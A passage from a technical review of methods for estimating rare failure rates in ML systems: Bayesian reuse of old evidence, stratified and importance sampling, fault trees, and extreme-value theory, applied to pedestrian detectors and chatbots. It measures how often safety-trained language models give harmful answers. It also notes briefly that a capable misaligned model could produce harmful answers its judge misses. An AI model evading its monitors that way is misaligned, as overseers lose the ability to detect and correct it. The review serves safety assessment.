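| 100,000 | 12,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 112,000 |

A's first success lowers confidence in B. Until then, the most pessimistic prior gives 5% probability to the case where A always fails and B is excellent, and the success rules that case out. Further successes by A make it less likely that both detectors narrowly miss the requirement, so the number of demands B needs falls, to as few as 4,800.

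After that, the trend reverses. The prior also gives 5% probability to A being flawless and B narrowly missing the requirement. A very long record makes it increasingly probable that A is flawless, so B needs more testing to compensate. None of the stated beliefs rule out that an excellent A makes a bad B more likely, though few engineers would believe it. Salako and colleagues say such a result should prompt a check for anything relevant the assessor has left out, and they warn against choosing whichever formal statement gives the best answer.

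Evidence of improvement does not affect the result if it is weaker than the other beliefs. For example, if the assessor is 90% confident that each detector meets the stricter goal, raising c from 60% to 80% does not change the result. Stronger evidence of improvement helps most when the assessor is less sure about the goal.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found a condition that removes these oddities. The condition, which they call unconditional improvement, is that the assessor is equally confident in the improvement whatever A's pfd is. An excellent record for A then can't count against B. As A's record grows, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches the value given by the single-system formula from conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), with c replacing the assessor's confidence in the stricter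 goal. In theory, if c is 95%, B needs no new testing to reach 95% confidence.

An added monitor can satisfy this condition, and so can a design change that a fault-tree analysis shows to be safer. A general tendency for one class of systems to beat another is not enough, so the share of model pairs that a benchmark orders correctly is not enough either. A's record would also have to be far longer. A detector with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 has a 96% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure, but one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance, so a failure-free record of that length barely distinguishes them.

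Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, found that old evidence is most valuable soon after a change, when there is little evidence from the new system. Old evidence can still be worth much less than new evidence. In an example with a change of season, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated that 1,000 old driving scenarios replaced only about 120 new ones.

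### Proven in use and equivalence rules

A "proven in use" argument cites a component's past operation as evidence of its reliability. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508 accepts this only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, so A's record could not support B. They consider this rule too strict. Small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though somewhat less than before.

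Other rules compare the new system with the old one. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent" to its previous level. The US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process gives simplified approval to a medical device if its maker shows it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Neither approach specifies how confident the assessor must be in the equivalence, or how to combine that confidence with new tests. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, warns that proven-in-use guidelines have the same gap, and that this can lead to over-optimistic claims.

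The belief that a new situation is no worse than an old one can be wrong, with serious consequences. Engineers reused an inertial platform that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inquiry into Ariane 5's failed flight as evidence that this belief was wrong.

Even if B is no worse overall, it can shift risk from some people to others, as Koopman and Widen point out in their work on how safe automated vehicles need to be. If B misses fewer pedestrians in total but more of them at night, people who walk home from late shifts face more risk than before.

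## How is a failure rate built up from the conditions in which the component will be used?

The methods so far treat a detector's demands as one stream. Salako and Muhammad, for example, assume a stable operational profile and a fixed slice of operation. A carmaker can also measure the detector separately in each set of conditions and weight the results by how often those conditions occur:

pfd = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ

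Here wᵢ is the share of real demands that fall under condition i, and pᵢ is the probability of failure on demand (pfd) within that condition. This is the earlier sum over single inputs, with the inputs grouped by condition.

Suppose that the carmaker divides driving into dry days, dry nights and rain, and tests detector B in each:

| Condition | Share of real demands | Demands tested | Failures | Failures per 100,000 | Contribution to pfd, per 100,000 |
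|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 100,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Dry night | 20% | 50,000 | 10 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Rain | 10% | 20,000 | 6 | 30 | 3.0 |
| All | 100% | 170,000 | 18 | | 8.4 |

The estimated pfd is 8.4 in 100,000, slightly better than the required 1 in 10,000. Dividing the 18 failures by the 170,000 tests would give a higher figure, 10.6 in 100,000, because the tests contain more night and rain than real driving does.

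To turn this estimate into an upper bound, the carmaker needs its variance. The variance of each measured failure rate is about pᵢ/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of tests, so the variance of the total is Σ wᵢ²pᵢ/nᵢ. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.0 in 100,000. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 11.7 in 100,000, so B has not met the requirement. At the same failure rates, the carmaker would need more than four times as many tests to meet it.

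Testing by condition, or stratified testing, can reduce that number. The estimate is most precise when the number of tests in each condition is proportional to wᵢ√pᵢ, which here means 41% on dry days, 37% on dry nights and the rest in rain. This takes about 30% fewer demands than sampling at random from the profile. The carmaker can also reuse the failure rates elsewhere. In a city with 50% dry days, 20% dry nights and 30% rain, they give a pfd of 14 in 100,000.

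But stratifying doesn't reduce the number of demands needed in a failure-free test. If B passes 10,000 demands in each condition, the 30,000 successes support an upper limit on its failure rate no lower than 2.1 in 10,000, because all of B's undiscovered failures could occur on dry days, which make up 70% of real demands but only a third of the tests.

Weighting by use can also change which faults are worth fixing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

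### Dividing the inputs into very small cells

A condition such as "dry night" covers many different images, and a network can change its answer when an image changes only slightly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed dividing inputs into far smaller groups and testing random variations of the inputs within each. Dong and colleagues extended this reliability model to images. The model's output is the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi).

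Their running example is a classifier for points in a square, where each input is only two numbers between 0 and 1. The model has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between recorded points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so they used cells with sides of 0.004. That makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
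2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that a real input falls in cell i. They used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each recorded point and adds up the bumps. Cells between recorded points then get some probability too.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong, by trying random points. Any recorded points in the cell supply the correct label. If there are none, the classifier's own majority answer counts as correct. If the recorded points have different labels, the whole cell counts as misclassified.
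4. Multiply and add: pmi = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ. The upper bound is this estimate plus a multiple of its standard deviation.

If the errors in all these estimates are independent, the variance of the pmi is

Σᵢ [λᵢ² V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² V(λᵢ) + V(Opᵢ) V(λᵢ)]

where V is the variance of each estimate. The formula also works for broad conditions. If the share of each of B's three conditions is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, B's upper bound rises only from 11.7 to 12.0 in 100,000.

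For the points in the square, Dong and colleagues obtained a pmi of 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. The bound is so close to the estimate partly because the calculation treats the errors in 62,500 cells as independent, so they mostly cancel. But all the cell probabilities come from one fitted distribution, so the errors in neighbouring cells probably go in the same direction. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify in practice.

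The rule for empty cells is a bigger problem for safety. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the model scores that cell as perfect. A detector that misses every open umbrella at dusk would get a perfect score on those inputs unless somebody had recorded and labelled one. Dong and colleagues concede that their assumption is strong where a classifier has such failure regions. The rule may be one reason the pmi is only about a quarter of the classifier's 1.8% test error, although they attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness.

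### From points to photographs

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, too many to divide the space of images into a complete grid. Dong and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximate image from them. They estimated the probability distribution over the compressed images, tested random pixel changes around a sample of the reconstructions, and took a weighted average of the results.

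This requires three main assumptions:

- *The correct label stays constant within a cell.* In the image collections that Dong and colleagues cite, pictures with different labels are far enough apart for this to hold. But a street scene has many objects, and in their underwater study they removed images with more than one label.
- *The recorded data match the operational profile.* Developers often balance a training set on purpose, so that it contains enough examples of rare classes. The assessor then has to reweight the data or collect unlabelled images from real use.
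- *The compressed version keeps what matters.* The reconstructions preserved the main objects and blurred the background. For a pedestrian detector, a distant child may be part of that background.

Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to make it fail:

| Images | Training | Test error | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
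| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the order reverses. The normally trained network has about half the other network's test error but three times its pmi. Which network is more reliable in use depends on how real images vary. The model treats every small pixel change within a cell as equally likely, whereas changes in light or weather alter many pixels together. A pmi of 31.5% could therefore be far too high for a camera that rarely produces random noise.

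The two vehicle studies show that adversarial training can help or harm reliability. In a simulated tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and tested pixel changes of up to 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision, a combined score for finding and classifying objects, from 0.917 to 0.854, but it also lowered the pmi. On a physical ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, mean average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Because of this larger loss, Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training could make the detector less reliable.

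Neither study compared the pmi with a failure rate measured in real use. In the closest check, the model's estimate for a medical decision tree with only 11 inputs agreed with the result from 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation but not the assumptions about images.

A pmi also covers only part of a detector's job. To keep inputs independent, Dong and colleagues use one image per object, the frame in which it first appears, and check whether the detector classifies the object correctly. They use separate measures for the object's position, the timing of the detection and the tracking, and an error in any of these can also make emergency braking fail.

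### Conditions with little data

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, return to broad situations that an engineer can name, such as "rain, high wind, night". Their method counts successes and failures separately for each situation. If the car assigns a probability of 80% to one situation and 20% to another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first situation's failure count and 0.2 to the second's. The method then weights the situations by how often they occur.

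The first simulation tested a pedestrian detector in eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, and the estimates for the rarest situations had the widest ranges. The simulation followed the method's own assumptions and always identified the situation correctly, so it mainly checked that the calculation works.

They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on driving images from the BDD100K dataset:

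| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. With only 22 people, who may come from a handful of images, the 25% is imprecise, but it is a clear reason for the carmaker to collect more foggy images or restrict use in fog. The miss rates are not pfds, because a distant, half-hidden person counts the same as one directly in front of the car.

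Combining the situations gives the same overall estimate as pooling the counts, 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that the pooled figure can be overconfident. Much of the increase, though, comes from their definition of uncertainty as 2/(n + 2) for n observations. A situation with n of the N total observations has weight n/N, so it adds about 2/N to the weighted total, however many observations it has. Twenty situations with many observations each therefore give roughly twenty times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector performs identically in all of them. If the images are independent draws from real use, the ordinary confidence interval for the pooled rate is valid. The results by situation are more useful for finding weak spots than for correcting that interval.

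Dividing the conditions more finely soon leaves too little data for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, so a test of 30,000 demands would supply about one demand for every two situations. Coarser divisions can hide differences, such as whether someone is wearing dark clothing at night. Herd and colleagues also point out that the weighted total leaves out any situation that nobody listed. Engineers therefore have to justify the list, and argument templates such as the one in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) include the question of how the component copes with changes in its surroundings, such as frost or dimmer light.

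### Dividing a system target among components

To divide a system's allowance among its components, Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value" to each data flow. In the underwater vehicle, a wrong value from the object detector could lead to erratic navigation and then a collision. They then use logic gates to join these chains of events into a fault tree.

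An OR gate means that any one of the input failures is enough to cause the output failure. Suppose that braking is allowed to fail on at most 2 in 10,000 demands, and that it fails if the camera, the detector, the control software or the brakes fail. The carmaker could allow 0.3 failures in 10,000 demands for the camera, 1.0 for the detector, 0.2 for the control software and 0.5 for the brakes, which add up to 2. If each part stays within its allowance, braking stays within the limit even if the failures are related, because the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the individual probabilities.

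Dong and colleagues drew the tree for the underwater vehicle but did not assign probabilities to it. They suggested basing the system target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but noted that the industry may lack such data.

### When components fail together

Under an AND gate, the system fails only if every component fails, so its failure rate depends heavily on whether the components fail independently. If a camera-based detector and a radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 independently, they both miss 1 in 10,000. If 10% of each one's misses have a shared cause that defeats both, the shared misses alone affect 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the combined rate is about 11 in 10,000. Even if only 1% of misses have a shared cause, the combined rate is 2 in 10,000, double the rate under independence. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta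 factor.

Components can also fail together without a shared fault, because some conditions are hard for both. Say that each sensor misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 9.1% at night, and that 10% of demands occur at night. Each still misses 1% overall. If their failures are independent within each condition, both fail on

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 8.3 in 10,000

demands, eight times as many as multiplying the overall rates suggests. The carmaker should therefore combine the components within each condition first, and only then weight the conditions.

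Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use this order of calculation for groups of language models. In their experiment, three models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard statements, and a program kept each statement that a majority reported. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini failed on none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash on 7 of 69, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 30 of 70. The vote failed on 1 of 70, which was much better than the two weaker models but no better than the best one.

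If the two weaker models failed independently, both would fail on about three of the 70 runs. The vote did slightly better than that. But each substance appeared ten times, and Gemini's failures all came from a single substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the plausible ranges for the vote and for the best model overlapped.

The voting program can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

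v + (1 − v)Φ

Adding models can reduce Φ, but the total never falls below v. In this experiment, a voter that failed on 5% of demands would have erased most of the advantage over Gemini. Voting also can't correct an error that all three models receive from an earlier stage, such as the wrong web page.

### Weighting a language model's failures by real traffic

For a chatbot, the conditions can be categories of request. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful test prompts in a category that the model doesn't refuse by that category's share of real traffic:

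estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Two rows of their main table do not multiply out. The appendix shows that the prevalences are right, but that the refusal rates and results for sexual content and for violence and extremism have changed places. The corrected figures are:

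| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real traffic | Estimated frequency per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

After the correction, sexual content has the highest frequency, accounting for about 90% of the total, whereas the main table puts violence and extremism first. The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points between categories, but the estimated frequencies differ about a thousandfold.

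These frequencies are rough because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, WildChat's users may not resemble those of another service. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category, and that every answer the model gives is a failure. A real request about violence may come from a novelist or a history student, and answering it may do no harm. Frequency also doesn't measure severity, so a rare answer about self-harm could matter more than many answers about sex.

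*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) accounts for uncertainty in this kind of calculation. It groups tasks into domains and subdomains and uses a range of Bayesian priors instead of a single one, which gives a range of failure probabilities for each task type and for the whole profile.

Their data show how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If the share of a user's questions that resemble the harder test rises from 10% to 90%, the expected failure rate rises from about 13% to about 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same change raises its expected failure rate only from about 11% to about 15%. The team based its default profile on the sizes of the benchmarks, not on records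 of what people ask.

Their method also lets results from one task type inform estimates for related ones. This helps when data are scarce, but it makes the estimate for one task type depend partly on performance on others. In the chemical hazards experiment, which used the same method, none of the three models failed on substances with a single hazard statement in 18 to 20 runs each, yet the upper ends of their estimated failure ranges were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. These figures differed mainly because the models had failed at different rates on the other substances. An assessor who uses results this way has to justify the assumption that the two kinds of task are related.

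Independence is harder to defend for chatbots than for single images. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session, because an early mistake in a long conversation can affect every later answer. Zhao adds that rewording a request can change the model's behaviour even when the task stays the same. A category's failure rate therefore depends on how users phrase their requests as well as what they ask for.

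## Can rare failures be measured by sampling them more often than they occur?

Detector B handles most demands in an ordinary test correctly, so those demands reveal little about how it fails. A carmaker that can choose its test demands, for example in a simulator, can use importance sampling. It tests mostly on demands where B is likely to fail, then corrects for this by giving less weight to failures on the demands it oversampled.

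As before, OP(x) is the probability of demand x in real use. Let q(x) be its probability in the test. The carmaker draws n demands from q and estimates B's probability of failure on demand (pfd) as

estimated pfd = (1/n) Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) × OP(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The weight OP(x)/q(x) is the density ratio, which measures how often x occurs in use relative to testing. A demand that is 500 times as common in the test as on the road has a weight of 1/500.

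The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true pfd. Each draw is x with probability q(x), so one draw contributes on average

Σₓ q(x) × fail(x) × OP(x) / q(x) = Σₓ fail(x) × OP(x) = pfd

The q(x) cancels, so any q will do as long as it gives some probability to every real demand on which B fails.

Suppose that 1 demand in 1,000 is hard, such as a child running out between parked cars at night. B fails on 6% of hard demands and on no others, so its pfd is 6 in 100,000. An ordinary test of 10,000 demands would contain 0.6 failures on average. In the simulator, the carmaker makes half of the demands hard:

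| Demand | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Number tested | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 5,000 | 300 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.6 by 10,000 gives the right answer, 6 in 100,000, with an approximate 95% upper bound of 6.6 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would need about 5.2 million demands to reach the same precision. With only two kinds of demand, importance sampling is much like testing by condition, but it can also give each demand its own weight.

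The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Every draw would then contribute exactly the pfd, so the estimate would have no random error. But as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out, constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability. Practical methods approximate it from failures already found, so they need many examples of failure.

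A related method, multilevel splitting, reaches rare failures in stages. It needs a score for how close each demand came to failure, such as the time left to brake when B detected the pedestrian. The carmaker simulates 1,000 demands and keeps the 100 with the least time left, which sets a cut-off. It randomly varies copies of these, rejecting any variation that leaves more time than the cut-off, until it has 1,000 new demands. Then it repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. If one demand in ten reaches each cut-off and the fourth cut-off is failure itself, the estimated pfd is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains that the method replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It works less well for faults without near misses. If B detects everyone else in good time but never sees a person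 with an open umbrella, the score may not lead the search towards umbrellas.

### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Engineers have used importance sampling to test how automated vehicles respond to dangerous driving by others. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, modeled human drivers from a set of 403,581 recorded lane changes, then made the simulated drivers cut in more dangerously and weighted the resulting crashes. Driving 1,000 miles in this simulation exposed the automated vehicle to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, shortened tests of following another car by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

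Both studies covered short encounters. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan et al., 2021) extended the method to continuous highway traffic. Most simulated vehicles drove normally. At critical moments, the simulation made a risky move more likely only for the vehicle posing the greatest danger. It altered fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) used a trained neural network to choose the risky moves.

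The table shows how many 400-metre drives each method needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%:

| Vehicle tested | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, 2021 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| Second model, 2021 | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |
| Basic test, 2023 | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 |

In the 2023 study, the vehicle crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 drives in the dangerous traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic. The average crash therefore had a weight of about 1/20,000. The team also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic, and the crash rate in those drives matched the weighted rate. This agreement shows that the weighting worked, but not that either simulation gives the crash rate on real roads.

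### Repeated requests to a language model

Unlike the detector, a chatbot can give different answers to the same request, so each request has its own probability of producing a failure, called the per-input failure probability. Testing each request once reveals little about this probability.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, none using a jailbreak, to five open models that their developers had trained to be safe. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely word at each step, then sampled 10,000 more at random. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

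| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Angell and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as giving harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request, although the two models tie on single answers in the table.

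The right-hand column does not show how often users get harmful answers. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries.

These counts are also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 would by itself produce the whole 17.9%.

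Angell and colleagues drew answers from a version of each model that was more prone to harmful answers, to avoid taking 10,000 samples per request. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered version. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it saved the most samples when failures were rarest.

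Brute-force sampling can be used to check these estimates only when the failure rate is high enough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful answers. The method also produced much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm.

A chatbot's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the average of its failure probabilities on individual inputs, weighted by how often users send each one, so it depends on the exact wording of their requests. When another model reworded each request in 25 ways, without trying to get round the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

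### Sampling compared with extrapolation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the case where only the input is random. They asked how often a small language model would choose a particular token (a word or word fragment) as its next output. They tested three models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random text, choosing target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To establish these probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets even once.

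Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the target. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then extrapolated by calculating how much of the distribution's tail would produce the target. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the better extrapolation method. The simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

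That ranking depended partly on a correction for estimates of zero, which the methods often returned and the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which an assessor would not have. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The better extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own version of multilevel splitting was less biased, but it scored worse than extrapolation when the scoring rule penalised underestimates heavily. A safety assessor may prefer extrapolation despite its overestimates, since an estimate of zero would make a dangerous model look safe.

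Extrapolation can also succeed where sampling must fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search could find an input that produces one chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives its probability immediately. Neural networks rarely compute hashes, but some of their failures may be similarly hard to find by searching.

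### Failures that the sample misses

Suppose that B also has the umbrella fault, which affects 1 demand in 20,000, and that the carmaker has classed those demands as ordinary. B's true pfd is now 11 in 100,000, which is over the limit. The test of 10,000 demands, half of them hard, has a 78% chance of containing no open umbrella at dusk. If it contains none, the estimate is still about 6 in 100,000, with an upper bound of 6.6 in 100,000.

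If the test does contain one such umbrella, that failure has a weight of 1.998 and raises the estimate to 26 in 100,000. The estimates average 11 in 100,000 over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but most tests give a figure that is much too low. The error bar does not reflect this error because it is calculated from the spread of the observed results, which excludes failures that never appeared.

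More sampling helps only if the sampler can produce the missing failure. The carmaker would need about 120,000 draws for a 95% chance of including an umbrella, twice as many as in ordinary testing, because half of the draws go to hard demands. If the simulator has no umbrellas, the estimate will stay at 6 in 100,000 however long the test runs.

The calculated bound of 6.6 in 100,000 therefore relies on a belief that B does not fail on ordinary demands. The test included 5,000 ordinary demands, which is enough to show only that B's failure rate on such demands is below about 6 in 10,000. Even if the carmaker knew that hard demands contributed exactly 6 in 100,000, it would need about 75,000 ordinary demands without a failure to show that B met the requirement. Importance sampling greatly reduces the testing needed to measure a known kind of failure, but not the testing needed to rule out an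 unknown kind.

Statisticians have described the same problem in general terms. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) analyses a system with two separate failure regions and a sampler aimed at only one. The samples cluster in that region, so the estimate looks precise but can be far too low. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) warns that a sampler can find many failures and still miss the most probable ones. According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), a small estimated variance is necessary for a reliable result but does not guarantee one.

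This has happened in vehicle testing, where Feng, Sun and colleagues found that one way of training the simulated traffic produced more crashes, as intended, but made the weighted crash rate too low. They could detect the error by comparing that rate with the one from ordinary simulation, which requires the many runs that importance sampling is meant to avoid.

Continuing to draw some demands from the real profile, as Feng, Yan and colleagues did at critical moments, prevents extremely large weights but still leaves rare faults hard to find. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating the probability of a larger region that contains all the failures, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee requires that making a failing case more extreme in any respect never turns it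 into a success. That assumption may be reasonable for the gap between two cars, but it is hard to defend for a network that fails to detect umbrellas.

### The judge, the simulator and the assumed profile

Even when a sampler finds every kind of failure, the estimate depends on correct grading. In the detector example, if the grader marks one correct response to an ordinary demand as a failure, that mistake counts as much as 999 real failures on hard demands. Rechecking should therefore begin with the failures with the largest weights. For chatbots, Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge does not detect.

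The weights also depend on the assumed operational profile. If hard demands are twice as common as the carmaker assumed, B no longer meets the requirement, and the error bar doesn't include this uncertainty either. The same kind of weight can adjust existing test data to a new place of use, but this adjustment has the same weakness.

For vehicles, the profile comes from a simulator. Feng, Yan and colleagues used data from dry highways in daylight, so their crash rates do not cover rain or night driving. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* says that accelerated testing requires a realistic simulator, and adds that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. Testing a pedestrian detector also requires realistic images. If simulated pedestrians are easier for B to detect than real ones, the estimated failure probability will be too low even if the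 demands are weighted correctly.

Causing failures on purpose is harmless in a simulator but may do harm when the AI system being tested can act on the real world. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give this as a reason to extrapolate from the highest risks seen in ordinary testing instead.

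## Can extreme-value theory forecast failures too rare to appear in testing?

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the highest values in a sample to estimate how often even higher ones will occur. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record. In safety testing, it uses near misses to estimate how often failures will occur. This requires a measure of how close each demand came to failure, because a list of plain successes has no highest value.

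### Three kinds of tail

Averages of many independent draws tend towards a bell curve, almost whatever distribution the draws come from. A similar theorem, which grew out of work by Fisher and Tippett in 1928, covers the largest draw. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give the modern version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. If the largest of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The family depends on the original distribution's tail, which contains its rarest and most extreme values.

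| Family | Chance that the largest draw is at most z | Tail | Values that 1 draw in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 exceeds, in an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e⁻ᶻ) | Thins out roughly exponentially | 4.6, 6.9, 9.2 |
| Fréchet | exp(−z⁻ᶜ), for z > 0 | Heavy, so extremes can be enormous | 10, 32, 100 |
| Reverse Weibull | exp(−(−z)ᶜ), for z < 0 | Stops at a fixed limit | 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 |

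Here z is measured after shifting and rescaling, and c is a positive constant. In the examples, making the sample ten times larger raises the extreme by a constant amount for the exponential tail, multiplies it by a constant factor for the heavy tail, and moves it closer to the limit for the bounded tail.

Engineers often fit every value above a high threshold u instead of only the largest. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use the standard formula for this, the generalised Pareto distribution. Among values above u, the share that exceed it by more than y is approximately

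(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

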